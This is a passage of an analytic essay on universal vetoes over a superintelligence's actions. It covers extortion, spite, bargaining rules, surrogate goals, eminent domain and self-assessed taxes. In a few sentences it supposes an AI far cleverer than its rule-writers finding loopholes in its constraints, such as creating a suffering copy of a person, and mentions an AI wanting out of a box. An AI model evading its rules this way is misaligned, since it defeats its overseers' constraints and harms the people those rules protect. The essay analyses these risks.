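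Stopping Victor is harder still, because he needs only one seller. If a ban deterred all but one person in a million, eight thousand people would still be willing to sell. The machine could instead cancel any veto that it found someone had bought. This would work well if the machine could detect every payment, but it would also endanger sincere objectors. Victor might pay Ana to veto something that she would have vetoed anyway, and she would then lose 20 if the machine cancelled her veto. Worse, someone who wanted the action to go ahead could send her unrequested money and report her. To avoid these mistakes, the machine would need to know what she would have done without the payment, and if it knew that, it could act on it and ignore the money.

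### Keeping vetoes secret

Secret ballots protect elections from bribery because the buyer can't check how people voted. In Dal Bó's green space example, secrecy raises the developer's costs from three pennies to 200, because she can no longer reward decisive votes and must fully compensate two of the three neighbours.

Secret ballots are less effective against vote buying under a unanimity rule. When an action passes, everyone must have consented, so anyone who paid Ben to consent knows that he did. Victor can also buy a veto without seeing the ballots, by promising Ben 11 if the action fails, no matter who blocks it. Ben can then secure the 11 by vetoing. Secrecy does defeat the trick with two pennies, because Victor can no longer tell whether there was only one veto. That raises what he must pay from almost nothing to just over 10.

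The machine could also cancel some proposals at random, so that a failed proposal is weaker evidence of a veto. Suppose it cancels one in ten. If Ben consents, he has a 10% chance of Victor's money and a 90% chance of his own gain. If he vetoes, he gets the money for certain. He still sells his veto for anything over 10, and the community loses a tenth of its proposals.

Secrecy both helps and hurts sincere objectors. It protects Ana from neighbours who would blame her for a blocked action, and from anyone who might threaten her if they knew how she voted. But she can't receive compensation without identifying herself, at least to the machine. Secrecy also protects Ben, because nobody can shun him for a veto they can't trace to him. However, he can't prove that he carried out his threat, which makes it harder for him to build a reputation for following through.

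### Refusing to pay

The others could commit in advance never to pay for consent. Once Ben believes them, he has no reason to veto, and they lose nothing by committing. But the commitment has to bind everybody, because Ben asks for only 5, and any one of the 98 people who stand to gain 10 could pay him alone and still come out ahead. A machine that handled all transfers could enforce the commitment by blocking that payment.

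A blanket refusal hurts Ana just as a ban does. It is also dangerous if Ben has also committed himself, such as with a binding instruction to veto unless he gets paid, because then the action fails and neither side can back down. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that negotiate for people, points out that a policy of never giving in also harms the other party, so a negotiator who adopts one has to judge the strength of each side's bargaining position.

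Under a softer commitment, which Yudkowsky has proposed for negotiations between parties with different ideas of fairness, the others accept an excessive demand only some of the time. Suppose Ben is content with his gain of 10 but demands 5 more. If the others accept with a probability just under two-thirds, and he vetoes whenever they refuse, he can expect slightly less than 10, so he would do better not to ask. If he asks anyway, the others still get their benefit almost two-thirds of the time. The probability must fall as the demand rises, to below 1 in 11 if he demands 100 more. This works for Ana too, but the others must know roughly what she loses. If they think that she gains 10, they will treat her fair request for 21 as extortion and usually refuse it.

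### Paying everyone the same

Another defence is to give any payment for consent to everybody. If the community pays Ben 5, it pays the other 99 people 5 as well. Everyone contributes 5 and gets 5 back, so Ben's threat gains him nothing. If the money comes from wealth that the machine has created, each unit he demands costs 100 units, or eight billion in a world of eight billion people, which makes it easy to refuse him.

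Equal payments are fair only between people who lose about the same amount, so they fail Ana, who needs a little over 20 when most people need nothing. Paying 21 to all 100 people would cost 2,100, more than twice what the action is worth. If the community funded the payments equally, she would contribute 21, receive 21, and still lose 20.

Payments that people receive only if the action goes ahead do help against Victor, because they make every veto more expensive to buy. If the machine can afford to pay everyone 5 on top of Ana's compensation, her price rises from just over 1 to just over 6, though Victor may still find that cheap.

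### Bargaining rules that don't reward threats

Instead of banning payments, a designer could divide the gains by a formula that ignores threats. Nash's solution with threats, by contrast, rewards anyone who finds a way to hurt others more than himself. The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value is a later attempt at the threat-resistant rule that Diffractor was looking for.

In the simplest case, one side chooses an action and the other can only pay. The rule gives the side that acts what it would get by doing whatever suits it best without payments, and leaves the rest of the surplus to the payer. Suppose everyone except Ben has agreed. Without payments he would consent and gain 10, so he gets 10 and the others keep 960. An even split would have given him 485. If Ana is the only one left, she would veto without payment and get 0. The rule therefore gives her exactly 20 to cover her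 loss, and the others share the remaining 970. In practice they would add a small amount so that she preferred to accept.

Ana gets compensation and Ben gets no ransom because the formula starts from what each of them would actually want to do. This distinction was hard to draw with the philosophers' baselines.

When everyone can veto, the rule calculates shares as if people acted one after another, with those who act early paying the later ones just enough to win their cooperation. Each person's share is the average over every possible order. The rule's inventor proved that nobody gets less than she can guarantee for herself or more than the best she could have without payments. Both limits are 0 for Ana, so she gets 0. The other 99 people, including Ben, are in identical positions, so they share 970 equally and get about 9.8 each.

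The rule also withstands what its inventor calls destruction buttons, which let people destroy each other's gains without losing anything themselves. Adding them to a game doesn't change anyone's share. The rule is less effective against threats that apply only to certain outcomes, which can still benefit the person making them. For example, someone in the east of a town could threaten to veto every factory site except the western one. His gain is limited by the best result available to him without payments, however much he could hurt the others.

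The proofs also assume that people can pay one another. Without money, or when no amount of money makes up for a loss, there may be several ROSE solutions, and people have to bargain over which to use. Nobody has yet proved that one always exists in these cases.

People who have already spent money lose the most under this rule. Suppose a baker spends $1 on a loaf that he will throw away if he can't sell it. The rule prices the loaf at about a cent, because he has no better use for it once it is baked. Bakers who expected this would stop baking unless they agreed on a price first. Similarly, someone who spent ten years developing a process that the cure needs, and who has no other use for it, would get almost nothing for her consent. A veto would have let her bargain for more, and it isn't obvious that this would have been extortion.

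### Making a failed threat less destructive

All these defences try to discourage threats, whereas safe Pareto improvements reduce the damage when bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes people who rely on delegates, such as AI systems, to bargain for them and can't assign probabilities to what those delegates will do. The people change the delegates' instructions so that everyone does at least as well as under the original ones, however the bargaining turns out.

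Surrogate goals are one version of this. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* describes an AI agent that someone might threaten with a harmful act. Its owner also makes it care about preventing some harmless act, just as much as it cares about preventing the harmful one. The agent then gives in to both kinds of threat equally often, so the threatener loses nothing by switching to the harmless act. If talks break down, he carries out a threat that hurts nobody. The owner doesn't have to judge who has the stronger bargaining position. But a threatener who doubts the arrangement will go back to the original threat.

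In the case of a veto, the community's delegates could agree to treat a worthless token as if it were the cure. Ben would then threaten to destroy the token instead of blocking the cure. The others would pay him as often as before, and when they refused, he would destroy the token and everyone would still get the cure. His income from extortion wouldn't fall, and it could rise because he would no longer lose his own cure by carrying out the threat. His incentives would stay the same only if he lost 10 by destroying the token.

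Ana's veto has to work differently. When she refuses, she needs the machine to stop the action, and she would lose 20 if it redirected her veto to a token. The machine could redirect only the vetoes of people who would benefit from the action, but it would then have to decide whose objections were sincere. If it misjudged a sincere objector, she would lose her protection without being paid.

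## Veto-holders who want to block or to harm

If nobody could pay anyone, Ben would consent and Ana would veto, so asking what people would do without payments distinguishes the two. It doesn't distinguish Ana from Cleo, who would also veto. Cleo gains 10 from the action but still wants to stop it, because she minds the others' gains more than she values her own. Refusing to pay her doesn't deter her, since she never wanted money. The ROSE value doesn't help either. It starts from what people would do without payments, so it would compensate her as if she had a real loss like Ana's.

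### What Cleo would accept

Unlike Ana's price, which depends only on what she loses, Cleo's depends on how well everyone else does. In the earlier example, the others gain 960 between them, and each unit they gain is as bad for Cleo as losing 0.011 units herself, so the action leaves her 0.56 worse off overall. She will consent for a little over 0.55, which the community can easily afford, because the payment makes her richer and the others poorer, and she likes both.

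The more malicious a veto-holder is, the higher her price for agreeing. Suppose Cleo would give up *m* units of her own to make the others lose one unit. Her reservation price is then (960*m* − 10)/(1 + *m*), and if the others pay it, they keep 970/(1 + *m*) between them.

| What Cleo would give up to cost the others 1 | Payment she needs | What the others keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.011 | 0.55 | 959 |
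| 0.1 | 78 | 882 |
| 1 | 475 | 485 |
| 10 | 872 | 88 |

The stronger Cleo's malice, the closer her price comes to everything the others stood to gain. Improving the action doesn't help, because if the machine doubled every gain and loss in this example, her price would double too. In the land assembly experiment with four owners, by contrast, groups agreed more often when more was at stake.

A single malicious veto-holder like Cleo always leaves something for the others, but several together may leave nothing. Suppose each of them would give up 1 unit to make other people lose 7, and resents everyone else's gains, including those of the other malicious people. Each will consent only if she gets at least an eighth of the surplus. At that share, her own gain exactly offsets her resentment of the other seven-eighths, which she weighs at one-seventh of its value. Eight such people would need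 the entire surplus, and no division would satisfy nine.

This assumes that Cleo's resentment grows in proportion to what others gain, which may be wrong. When economists asked people in 1992 how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average answers were all between $78 and $88. Hatred of strangers may depend just as little on how many strangers there are. If so, Cleo's resentment would level off, and the machine could outweigh it with a payment tiny compared with the gains of billions of people. But some people would refuse any payment, because they think taking it would be wrong or because they enjoy the blocking itself.

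### Eight people in eight billion

Suppose one person in a billion would veto every proposal, whatever the machine paid them. Among 8.2 billion people, we should expect about eight such people. The chance of there being none is *e*^(−8.2), or about 0.03%, so the machine would almost certainly never act.

For a 99% chance that no such blocker exists, they would have to be rarer than about one in 820 billion people. That is about seven times the number of people who have ever been born, which demographers estimate at 117 billion. Waiting for the current blockers to die wouldn't help much either, because with about 130 million births a year, a rate of one in a billion produces a new blocker every seven or eight years.

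The calculation assumes that each person's chance of being a blocker is independent of everyone else's. If all blockers instead belonged to a sect of 8,200 members that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, the average number of blockers would be the same, but the chance of having none would be 99.9%. Hatred does spread through movements, so the calculation is somewhat too pessimistic. But lone attackers also exist, and it takes only one person to block.

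It also matters whether the same people always object. If they do, the others at least know whom to deal with. If instead each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of vetoing any proposal in a fit of temper, the blockers are different people each time. A machine that resubmitted the same proposal every day would wait about ten years, on average, for a day when nobody objected.

### How common spite is

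The best-known experiments on spite let people destroy each other's money. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald put participants in groups of four, gave some of them an undeserved advantage, and let everyone pay to destroy the others' earnings anonymously. Destroying a pound cost between 2p and 25p. Nearly two-thirds destroyed some money, although they gained nothing by it. Someone who pays 14p to destroy a pound is about as malicious as the people in the example above, where nine were enough to rule out any division.

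Not all of this burning was malicious. Participants burned more of the richer players' money, and many seemed to care whether a player had deserved that wealth. They also had little else to do at that stage, so some may have thought the experimenters expected them to burn something.

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh removed much of the fairness motive by giving two players equal chances to destroy part of each other's earnings, with nothing to gain from it. When victims could see who was responsible, players chose to destroy money in fewer than one in ten decisions. When chance sometimes destroyed money too, so victims couldn't be sure whom to blame, players chose to destroy it in roughly four in ten. A secret veto would protect Ana from angry neighbours, but it would also keep people from knowing whether to blame Cleo.

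These experiments may overstate how many people would block a cure, because nobody in them gave up more than a little money. The ultimatum game provides better evidence on high stakes. One person proposes how to split a sum, and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Steffen Andersen and colleagues played it in villages in India for sums worth up to about 1,600 hours of work (*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, 2011). At the highest stakes, refusals dropped to just one of 24 people, even though the offers were often very unequal. That is reassuring about ordinary people, but the refusal rate would have to fall by a further factor of about 40 million to reach one in a billion.

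Under a universal veto, Cleo would also destroy far more relative to what she gives up than anyone could in a laboratory. If everyone gains equally from an action, blocking it destroys her own gain and those of 8.2 billion others, so she gives up about one eight-billionth of a unit for each unit of harm. A person who would never pay 2p to burn a pound might still block the action on those terms, unless she cares about her own loss.

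Surveys reach more people than experiments, but respondents face no consequences for their answers. Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed a scale for the "need for chaos", a wish to see the existing order destroyed. In one of their early surveys, about a quarter of respondents agreed that society should be burned to the ground. Later work with the scale in four English-speaking countries suggested that some high scorers want to rebuild society afterwards, while others enjoy destruction for its own sake. Only the second group resembles Cleo. In questionnaires on spite, more than 20% of people have agreed that they would take a punch if someone they disliked would get two.

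A recent online survey asked people in several countries about eternal punishment, including whether they would create a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The researchers kept 1,084 of 2,980 participants after removing those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers. Such punishment was consistently endorsed by 10–14% of American respondents and 16–19% of Chinese respondents. Critics suspected that careless answers inflated the Chinese figure in particular. The researchers replied that hardly anyone answering at random would count as endorsing it, because that required choosing "forever" from 11 durations.

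Even if these figures are accurate, few of those people would give up a cure for the sake of their view. But 10% of humanity is 820 million people, and if one in a hundred million of them acted on that view, there would be eight blockers.

People's past actions are more informative than what they say they would do. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the airliner into a French mountainside, killing himself and 149 others. Airlines screen their pilots, and the world has a few hundred thousand of them, so one such case is a rate thousands of times higher than one in a billion. The co-pilot was severely depressed and probably didn't hate his passengers, but a machine that receives only a veto couldn't tell whether it came from depression or hatred.

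In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann worry about sadistic or psychopathic people who rise to power, as some of the worst dictators did. Most malevolent people never gain such power, because others stop them or refuse to follow them. A universal veto would let each of them block a superintelligence without persuading anyone.

### Gregg and Jeff

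People can also block everything out of moral conviction. In the discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*, Cederborg describes two such people, Gregg and Jeff. Both believe heretics must be punished, but they define heresy differently, and everyone alive is a heretic by at least one of their definitions.

Suppose a superintelligence relieves one sick woman's pain and affects nobody else. Somebody will consider her a heretic and think the world is worse now that she suffers less, so by his preferences he is worse off. If the superintelligence hurts her instead, she is worse off. So whatever it does to anyone's life, somebody objects, and no action is a Pareto improvement.

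A stricter version needs only Gregg and one heretic who doesn't want to suffer. Gregg thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and he would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. Compared with a world without the AI, Gregg is worse off if it leaves heretics alone, and the heretic is worse off if it punishes them. This is why Cederborg says in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that even inaction is unacceptable to someone. A designer could weaken the objection by measuring losses against a world in which the AI exists and does nothing. Gregg could then no longer object to its existence, but he could still object if it helped a heretic.

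The argument assumes that at least a few such convictions would survive reflection. Arbital gives the example of a man who wants revenge on the Capulets until someone explains what revenge does to a civilisation in the long run. A person who wants heretics punished because he thinks God commands it might stop if he learned that God doesn't. But others may simply feel that certain people deserve to suffer, and no fact contradicts that. If 820 million people favoured eternal punishment and reflection changed the minds of all but one in a million of them, 820 would remain.

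A designer could keep adjusting the method of reflection until nobody objected, but the result would express the designer's views more than Gregg's. According to *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024), another of Cederborg's posts, no thought experiment about impartial choice will persuade Gregg unless it turns him into a different person with a different morality. If living people hold the vetoes, he can cast his based on the opinions he has today.

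Gregg and Jeff must also be impossible to buy off, even with greater influence over the far future. Most fanatics trade every day with people they consider heretics, but buying bread from a heretic is a smaller concession than letting a machine that spares heretics run the world. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees and students about hypothetical peace deals that gave up something sacred to them. Adding money made the most committed participants angrier and more supportive of violence. They softened when the deal instead included a painful symbolic concession by the other side, so someone who can't be bribed may still be open to persuasion. It is harder to imagine a symbolic concession that would satisfy Gregg, who wants actual punishment.

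The last assumption, that Gregg's and Jeff's objections count, is the easiest to reject. When economists call a trade a Pareto improvement, they usually ignore the neighbour who resents the traders' gains. Cederborg doesn't want to count such objections either. He presents the absence of Pareto improvements as a reason to abandon a rule that tries to satisfy every preference about every outcome. I think the argument succeeds against such a rule, because eight billion people almost certainly include somebody like Gregg.

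*A necessary Membrane formalism feature* goes further and makes Gregg's disapproval a test. Gregg is content only if most people suffer horribly, so a designer should reject any machine he is happy with. His disapproval is not enough to show that a machine is good, since he would also reject one that tortured everyone, including the faithful. But a good machine has to act despite at least one person's sincere objection, so a designer who accepts this test cannot give everyone a veto.

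### Ignoring hostile preferences

If some objections don't count, the designer needs a rule to identify them. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* offers one candidate, which ignores a preference about a person unless the preference shows concern for her well-being or she approves. This gives each person influence over which preferences about her the machine adopts, without giving anyone special treatment.

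Suppose the machine applies this rule to the reasons behind each veto. Cleo's wish for the others to lose is about them, shows no concern for them and wouldn't get their approval, so the machine ignores it. It still counts her wish for her own 10 units, and on that basis she consents. She loses only the power to spoil things for others, and could still object if another action threatened her home.

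The rule also excludes Gregg's wish for punishment. But he can object that the machine itself is immoral, and the rule as written allows preferences about machines. The designer would have to add that an objection doesn't count if only a hostile act could satisfy it. The words "concern for her well-being" are another weak point, since many inquisitors believed that they were saving souls. If the rule uses the inquisitors' understanding of well-being, it allows the persecution it was meant to prevent. If it uses the victim's, it may also exclude a mother's wish that her addicted son stop taking drugs.

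The rule helps Ana less than a veto does, because it covers only what the machine wants for her, not everything that happens to her. *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* gives the example of someone who cares deeply about how the machine treats a historical monument. Other people may care just as deeply and want the opposite, so they can't all control the outcome. The rule avoids this conflict by giving each person influence only over the machine's preferences about herself. The monument's admirers may therefore prefer a world without the machine, even though it means them no harm. Ana could likewise lose her farm to a machine that means her no harm, so a designer who wants to protect her needs a veto as well as the filter.

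The filter can also exclude the preferences of people who aren't malicious. Suppose Edgar objects to an action because it gives half of its benefits to one rich family. He isn't worried about the family's well-being, and the family wouldn't approve of his objection. If he is worried about the poor, the rule counts his preference, but if he just thinks the inequality is wrong, it probably doesn't. The participants who burned undeserved money are equally hard to classify.

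Cederborg concedes that many cases would be arbitrary. He says the feature is still useful because a designer can reject any plan that clearly lacks it. This is enough for comparing designs on paper, but a working machine would have to classify every veto it received.

### Why not simply forbid harm?

A designer might try to avoid judging motives by letting people's machines pursue any goal but forbidding them to hurt anyone. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) suggests something close to this. Everyone would get a private utopia designed by an AI that acts on that person's wishes, and baseline rules would prevent unwanted torture and the use of a utopia as a weapon.

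Cederborg answers with the case of Steve, whose neighbour's AI believes it must punish him as a heretic. The rules require that anyone the AI creates consent to existing, so it creates a version of Steve who feels morally obliged to exist and suffers horribly from his own thoughts, without anyone torturing him. Steve would find this horrific if he knew, and no rule forbids it. Closing that loophole wouldn't make Steve safe, because an AI far cleverer than the people who wrote the rules can find loopholes they can't. Cederborg compares the problem to keeping an AI in a box, where it is better not to build one that wants to get out.

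Roko replied that the neighbour's AI shouldn't even know that Steve exists, and that giving everyone influence over a single machine's preferences would be "much more conflict-y" than giving them separate places. Roko has a point, because people would fight over which preferences count as being about whom. But separation doesn't work when people care about the same things, and many people care how strangers live. Cleo, for example, would not be satisfied with a private utopia if she knew everyone else had one too.

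Roko also suggested letting people stop something in another person's utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses, with both amounts then destroyed. Cederborg showed that people could use this kind of veto to harm others. Ten people with modest needs could give up nine-tenths of what they own to destroy everything nine others have, including whatever keeps them alive. Having to give up resources deters only people who want those resources, and the ten could live comfortably on the tenth they kept.

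### Removing the people themselves

Yudkowsky's fallback CEV, which takes over if the project's contributors reject what everyone would want, leaves out anyone who would disregard other people if given unchecked power. Arbital introduces this exclusion with a world in which 90% of people would happily own artificial people as slaves. The exclusion is meant as poetic justice, since people who would ignore everyone else have little ground to complain about being ignored.

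If a unanimity rule used the same test, Cleo would probably lose her veto, since she would use unlimited power to make others worse off. She would lose all of it, including her protection against a flood on her own land. Arbital sometimes describes the exclusion as removing only the ruthless part of a person, which would be gentler, but it doesn't explain how to separate that part from the rest. The test also misses someone who enjoys blocking things but would be a kind and attentive ruler.

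The argument from poetic justice doesn't work well against Gregg. He believes that heretics deserve punishment whoever is in charge, not that the powerful may do as they like, so he can consistently object to being excluded. He might even pass the test if saving souls counts as caring about welfare.

A sincere objector can fail the fallback's test. Suppose Ana is selfish and would neglect everybody if she ruled the world. Her loss of 20 is still real. Cederborg's filter would leave her objection in place, because it tests the preference behind the objection. The fallback tests her character, so she would lose her protection because of something she will never have the chance to do. If 90% of people failed, only one person in ten would keep a veto.

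### Who decides what counts as malice

Any filter gives power to whoever defines it. In Yudkowsky's procedure, contributors can only accept or reject a result, with votes weighted by contribution. This stops them from writing their preferences directly into the outcome, but whether anyone is excluded still depends on whether the contributors dislike what everyone would want. Arbital describes a related danger. If the ancient Greeks had built such a machine and looked at its plans, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. Greek contributors with a vote could have rejected that peaceful future and started excluding people who had done nothing wrong.

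From the 1960s, Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed many dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and treated a zeal for reforming society as a symptom. The diagnosis let the state avoid answering what the dissidents said. A filter for malicious vetoes could be used in the same way to dismiss anyone who objected to a superintelligence's plans, particularly if the people who wanted the plans to go ahead had also defined malice.

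A unanimity rule strengthens the temptation to disqualify opponents. A government gains little by disqualifying a single opponent under majority voting, but under unanimity the last objector can block the action alone. People who want the action therefore have a reason to keep widening the definition of who can be disqualified until no objectors are left.

An honest filter would also make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of humanity, or 82 million people, would really lose from an action, and eight others object out of malice. A test that wrongly rejects one sincere objector in a thousand would silence 82,000 of them, about 10,000 for each malicious one. A more cautious test might spare nearly all sincere objectors but have only a 90% chance of catching each malicious one. The chance of catching all eight would be 43%. Because missing even one would block the action, the designer is under pressure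 to choose the harsher test.

A superintelligence might read motives well enough to make such errors very rare, but the people whose vetoes it removed would have no way to check its judgment. If it relied on people's stated reasons instead, Cleo would claim to be worried about the noise. An objector it mistook for someone like Cleo would lose her veto without the compensation that a landowner receives under eminent domain.

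## Overriding a veto with compensation

A designer who can't reliably tell Ana from Cleo could stop asking why people object and ask only how much they would lose from an action. The machine would compensate everyone who loses and then act despite any objections. People would keep a claim to compensation but lose the power to block. In legal terms, this would replace a property rule with a liability rule.

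### Trading the veto for a payment

Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) introduced these terms and illustrated them with an imaginary tract of land called Guidacres. Its 1,000 owners each value their parcel at $8,000. A neighbouring town of 100,000 people wants a park there and would pay $100 a head on average. The land is therefore worth $10 million to the town and $8 million to its owners, but if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000 each, the town gives up. Under a liability rule, a public body prices each parcel and the town takes the land at that price. The town also has to tax its residents, because each could pretend not to care about parks and leave the others to pay.

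Suppose an assessor makes no mistakes in the community of 100. The machine pays Ana 20 and collects about 0.2 from each of the others.

| Person | Payment | Result, compared with the default | Power lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 20 | 0 | to refuse, or to ask for a share of the surplus |
| Ben | none | about +9.8 | to demand money for his consent |
| Cleo | none | about +9.8, less her displeasure at the others' gains | to spoil the action |

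This defeats Ben and Cleo without anyone having to identify them, but Ana now only breaks even. With a veto and Nash's solution, she would have come out 9.7 ahead.

Ben's best move is now to pretend that the action hurts him, so the assessor needs evidence that doesn't depend on what people say, such as the price of similar farms.

If the assessor's figure is too low, harmful actions can go ahead. Suppose that 60 people gain 10 each from an action and 40 people lose 20 each, a net loss of 200. If the assessor puts each loss at 14, those who gain can pay the 560 in compensation and still keep 40. Calabresi and Melamed use the same reasoning to explain why the law doesn't simply charge a thief the value of what he stole. His willingness to pay an official price doesn't prove that the thing is worth more to him than to its owner.

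They also describe a rule that legal writers had overlooked, under which the objector pays. In their example, a factory burns cheap coal, employs poor workers and pollutes a rich neighbourhood. The homeowners may make it switch to better coal but must compensate it. If the same rule applied to vetoes, anyone could block an action by compensating the others for the gains they missed. Ben would owe 980, so he would never carry out his threat. Cleo would also owe 980, and paying it would defeat her purpose, because the others would be as well off as if she had consented. But Ana would owe 990 to avoid a loss of 20, so in practice she would have no veto either.

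### Eminent domain in New London

Eminent domain is the best-tested liability rule of this kind. The US Constitution allows the government to take private property only for public use and only with just compensation. Courts interpret just compensation as fair market value, which leaves out any extra value a home has to its owner.

New London, Connecticut, approved a development plan in 2000, and when nine owners wouldn't sell, the city's development agent went to court to take their land. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the owners argued that the takings violated the public-use requirement, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the city by five votes to four. It read "public use" as "public purpose", counted new jobs and tax revenue as one, and deferred to the city's judgment that the area was distressed enough to need redevelopment. Justice Kennedy, who joined the majority, added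 that the government may not use a public benefit as a pretext for favouring a particular private party. The dissenters warned that nearly all real property was now open to condemnation.

The promised benefits didn't arrive. According to the O'Connor Institute's *Kelo v. New London*, the developer couldn't obtain financing and abandoned the project. Pfizer, whose new research centre next door had encouraged the plan, announced in 2009 that it was leaving the city, and the land stayed empty for well over a decade. Paying the owners more would not have changed the fact that they lost their homes for a project nobody built.

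Many states reacted by restricting their own powers. *Eminent Domain*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that just over half of state legislatures had changed their laws since June 2005. The office also heard complaints that officials sometimes stretched the definition of a blighted area to include sound properties. A state that bans takings for development but allows them for blight therefore gives much discretion to whoever decides what counts as blighted. A public-use test would constrain a superintelligence even less, because every action it proposes on behalf of humanity has a public purpose.

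*Private Takings* (Nosal 2008) uses a mathematical model to study takings that transfer land from one private owner to another, as in New London. These takings remove the holdout problem, but they also lead owners to invest less efficiently in their land, and the amount of redevelopment may even fall.

### Who gets too little

Munch (1976), in *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain*, questions whether compulsory purchase is more efficient than bargaining. Bargaining can lead to too little land assembly, but a buyer who can force sales at market value may take too much land, because that price leaves out the owners' attachment to their property. Both problems are worst where owners value similar properties very differently.

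Munch then examined what Chicago paid for about 770 properties in three renewal projects between 1962 and 1970. She estimated their market value from private sales in similar neighbourhoods. The owner of a property worth $7,000 received about $5,000, the owner of one worth $13,000 roughly broke even, and the owner of one worth $40,000 could receive two or three times its value. For the properties whose method of sale she knew, the average price was 39% above market value. Owners who settled averaged 45% above market value, and those who went to court averaged 27% above.

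Munch attributed this to the cost of going to court. A case takes a minimum number of hours however little the property is worth, and the city could spread those hours over several similar parcels. Owners of expensive buildings could hire better lawyers than the city's, but owners of cheap ones could hardly afford to fight. She inferred the market values from a statistical model and cautioned that the pattern might not hold where court costs work differently. Even so, a machine acting for billions of people would create a great many small claims and have an unlimited budget for arguing about them.

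Garnett, a law professor, thinks that scholars have exaggerated how badly owners do, because they look at what the Constitution requires and ignore what officials do in practice. Officials may avoid property that people are especially attached to, as Chicago did in the 1950s when it rerouted its freeways around Catholic churches. In Volokh Conspiracy's *Replacement, not Market, Value*, Garnett describes a 1971 federal law that requires federal agencies, and local ones that spend federal money, to make sure displaced owners can obtain a comparable home, which in effect guarantees them the cost of replacing their property. All of Munch's cases came before that law, so the poorest owners may have done better since. But a comparable house doesn't replace a particular one, and an individual homeowner can't resist a freeway as effectively as a parish can.

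### Asking Ana for her price

Market prices don't reflect what the farm means to Ana, and if the machine asks her, she has a reason to exaggerate. One solution is to tax her on the price she states, as one of the taxes in the experiment with four owners did. *A Harberger Tax on Patents*, in the newsletter Arpitrage, describes how the kings of Denmark did this for hundreds of years. Ships that passed through the Danish straits declared the value of their cargo and paid a tax on it, and the king could buy the cargo at the declared price. A captain who declared too little risked having to sell his cargo for less than it was worth, and one who declared too much paid extra tax.

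The economist Arnold Harberger proposed a similar tax on property in 1965. Posner and Weyl (2016), in *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, want to extend it to most kinds of property. Owners would regularly state a price, pay a percentage of it as tax, and have to sell to anyone who offered that price. They could still exclude anyone who didn't pay it. Robin Hanson, in *Between Property and Liability* on Overcoming Bias, presents such prices as a middle way between property rules and liability rules.

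Suppose Ana states a price *p* for her farm each year and pays a charge of *cp*, where *c* is the rate. The machine may override her objection by paying her *p*. If *v* is the least she would accept and *q*(*p*) is the chance that the machine overrides her at that price, her expected gain is *q*(*p*)(*p* − *v*) − *cp*, compared with keeping the farm and paying no charge.

If she raises her price by one unit from her true value, *p* = *v*, her charge rises by *c*. She also receives one more unit if the machine overrides her, which is worth *q*(*v*) on average, where *q*(*v*) is the chance of an override at her true value. The higher price makes an override slightly less likely, but this barely affects her, because at her true price she doesn't mind whether she keeps the farm. She therefore gains by overstating when *c* is below *q*(*v*) and by understating when it is above. The truth is her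 best report when *c* equals *q*(*v*).

For example, suppose that *v* is 20 and that the machine has a 25% chance each year of finding a use for the farm. The use is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 100, and the machine goes ahead if the use is worth more than Ana's price. At a price of 20, the chance of an override is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, so a charge of 20% makes her honest. With a charge of *c*, her best price is 60 − 200*c*.

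The last column of the table shows a hundred farmers like Ana who all stand in the way of one project worth a hundred times as much. Each states the price that is best for her given the prices the others state.

| Yearly charge | Price Ana states alone | Chance of an override | What she pays | Price each of 100 farmers states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 60 | 10% | 0 | 99 |
| 10% | 40 | 15% | 4 | 60 |
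| 20% | 20 | 20% | 4 | 20 |
| 25% | 10 | 22.5% | 2.5 | 0.2 |

Without a charge, the hundred farmers ask for so much that almost no project goes ahead. If the charge is five points too high, they state prices close to zero and the machine can take their farms for almost nothing. Each farmer's own price barely affects whether the project happens, so she mainly compares the charge with the chance of being paid. Getting the charge right matters more when the machine has to override more people at once.

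The right rate depends on Ana's true loss, which the designer was trying to find out. A neighbour who would lose 60 has only a 10% chance of being overridden at that price, so a 20% charge leads her to state 40. The machine can then take her farm for 20 less than it is worth to her. A single rate therefore underprotects the people with the strongest attachments, much as market value does.

Weyl and Zhang, in *Depreciating Licenses*, suggest choosing the rate by watching how often assets change hands, which would be easier than measuring each owner's loss. Their scheme covers licences to use public resources such as radio spectrum, which few people are attached to for their own sake. The rate also has to leave owners a reason to invest. If Ana plants an orchard that makes the farm worth 30 to her, she has to pay more each year or risk having to sell it for too little. Posner and Weyl weigh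 this discouragement against the benefit of honest prices, and arrive at 5 to 10% a year for most assets in the published version of their article (Posner and Weyl 2017).

In *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (Marginal Revolution, 2017), the economist Tyler Cowen describes the proposal as making people who would need a high price to sell live by what they are willing to pay. The two amounts can differ enormously. A widow might refuse 500 for her home, but at a charge of 20% she would owe 100 a year to state that price. If she can spare only 4 a year, she has to state a price of 20. Ana's charge of 4 a year adds up to the value of her farm after five years, even if nobody ever takes it. The machine could return the money to everyone in equal shares, but people with more to lose would still pay more than they got back.

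This burden also makes the method effective against Cleo. To be sure of blocking an action worth 960 to the others, she would have to state a price slightly above 960 and pay about 192. She would do this only if she would give up more than about a fifth of a unit for each unit the others lose. In a world of 8.2 billion people who would each gain 10, she would have to pay more than 16 billion.

### Letting the people affected decide together

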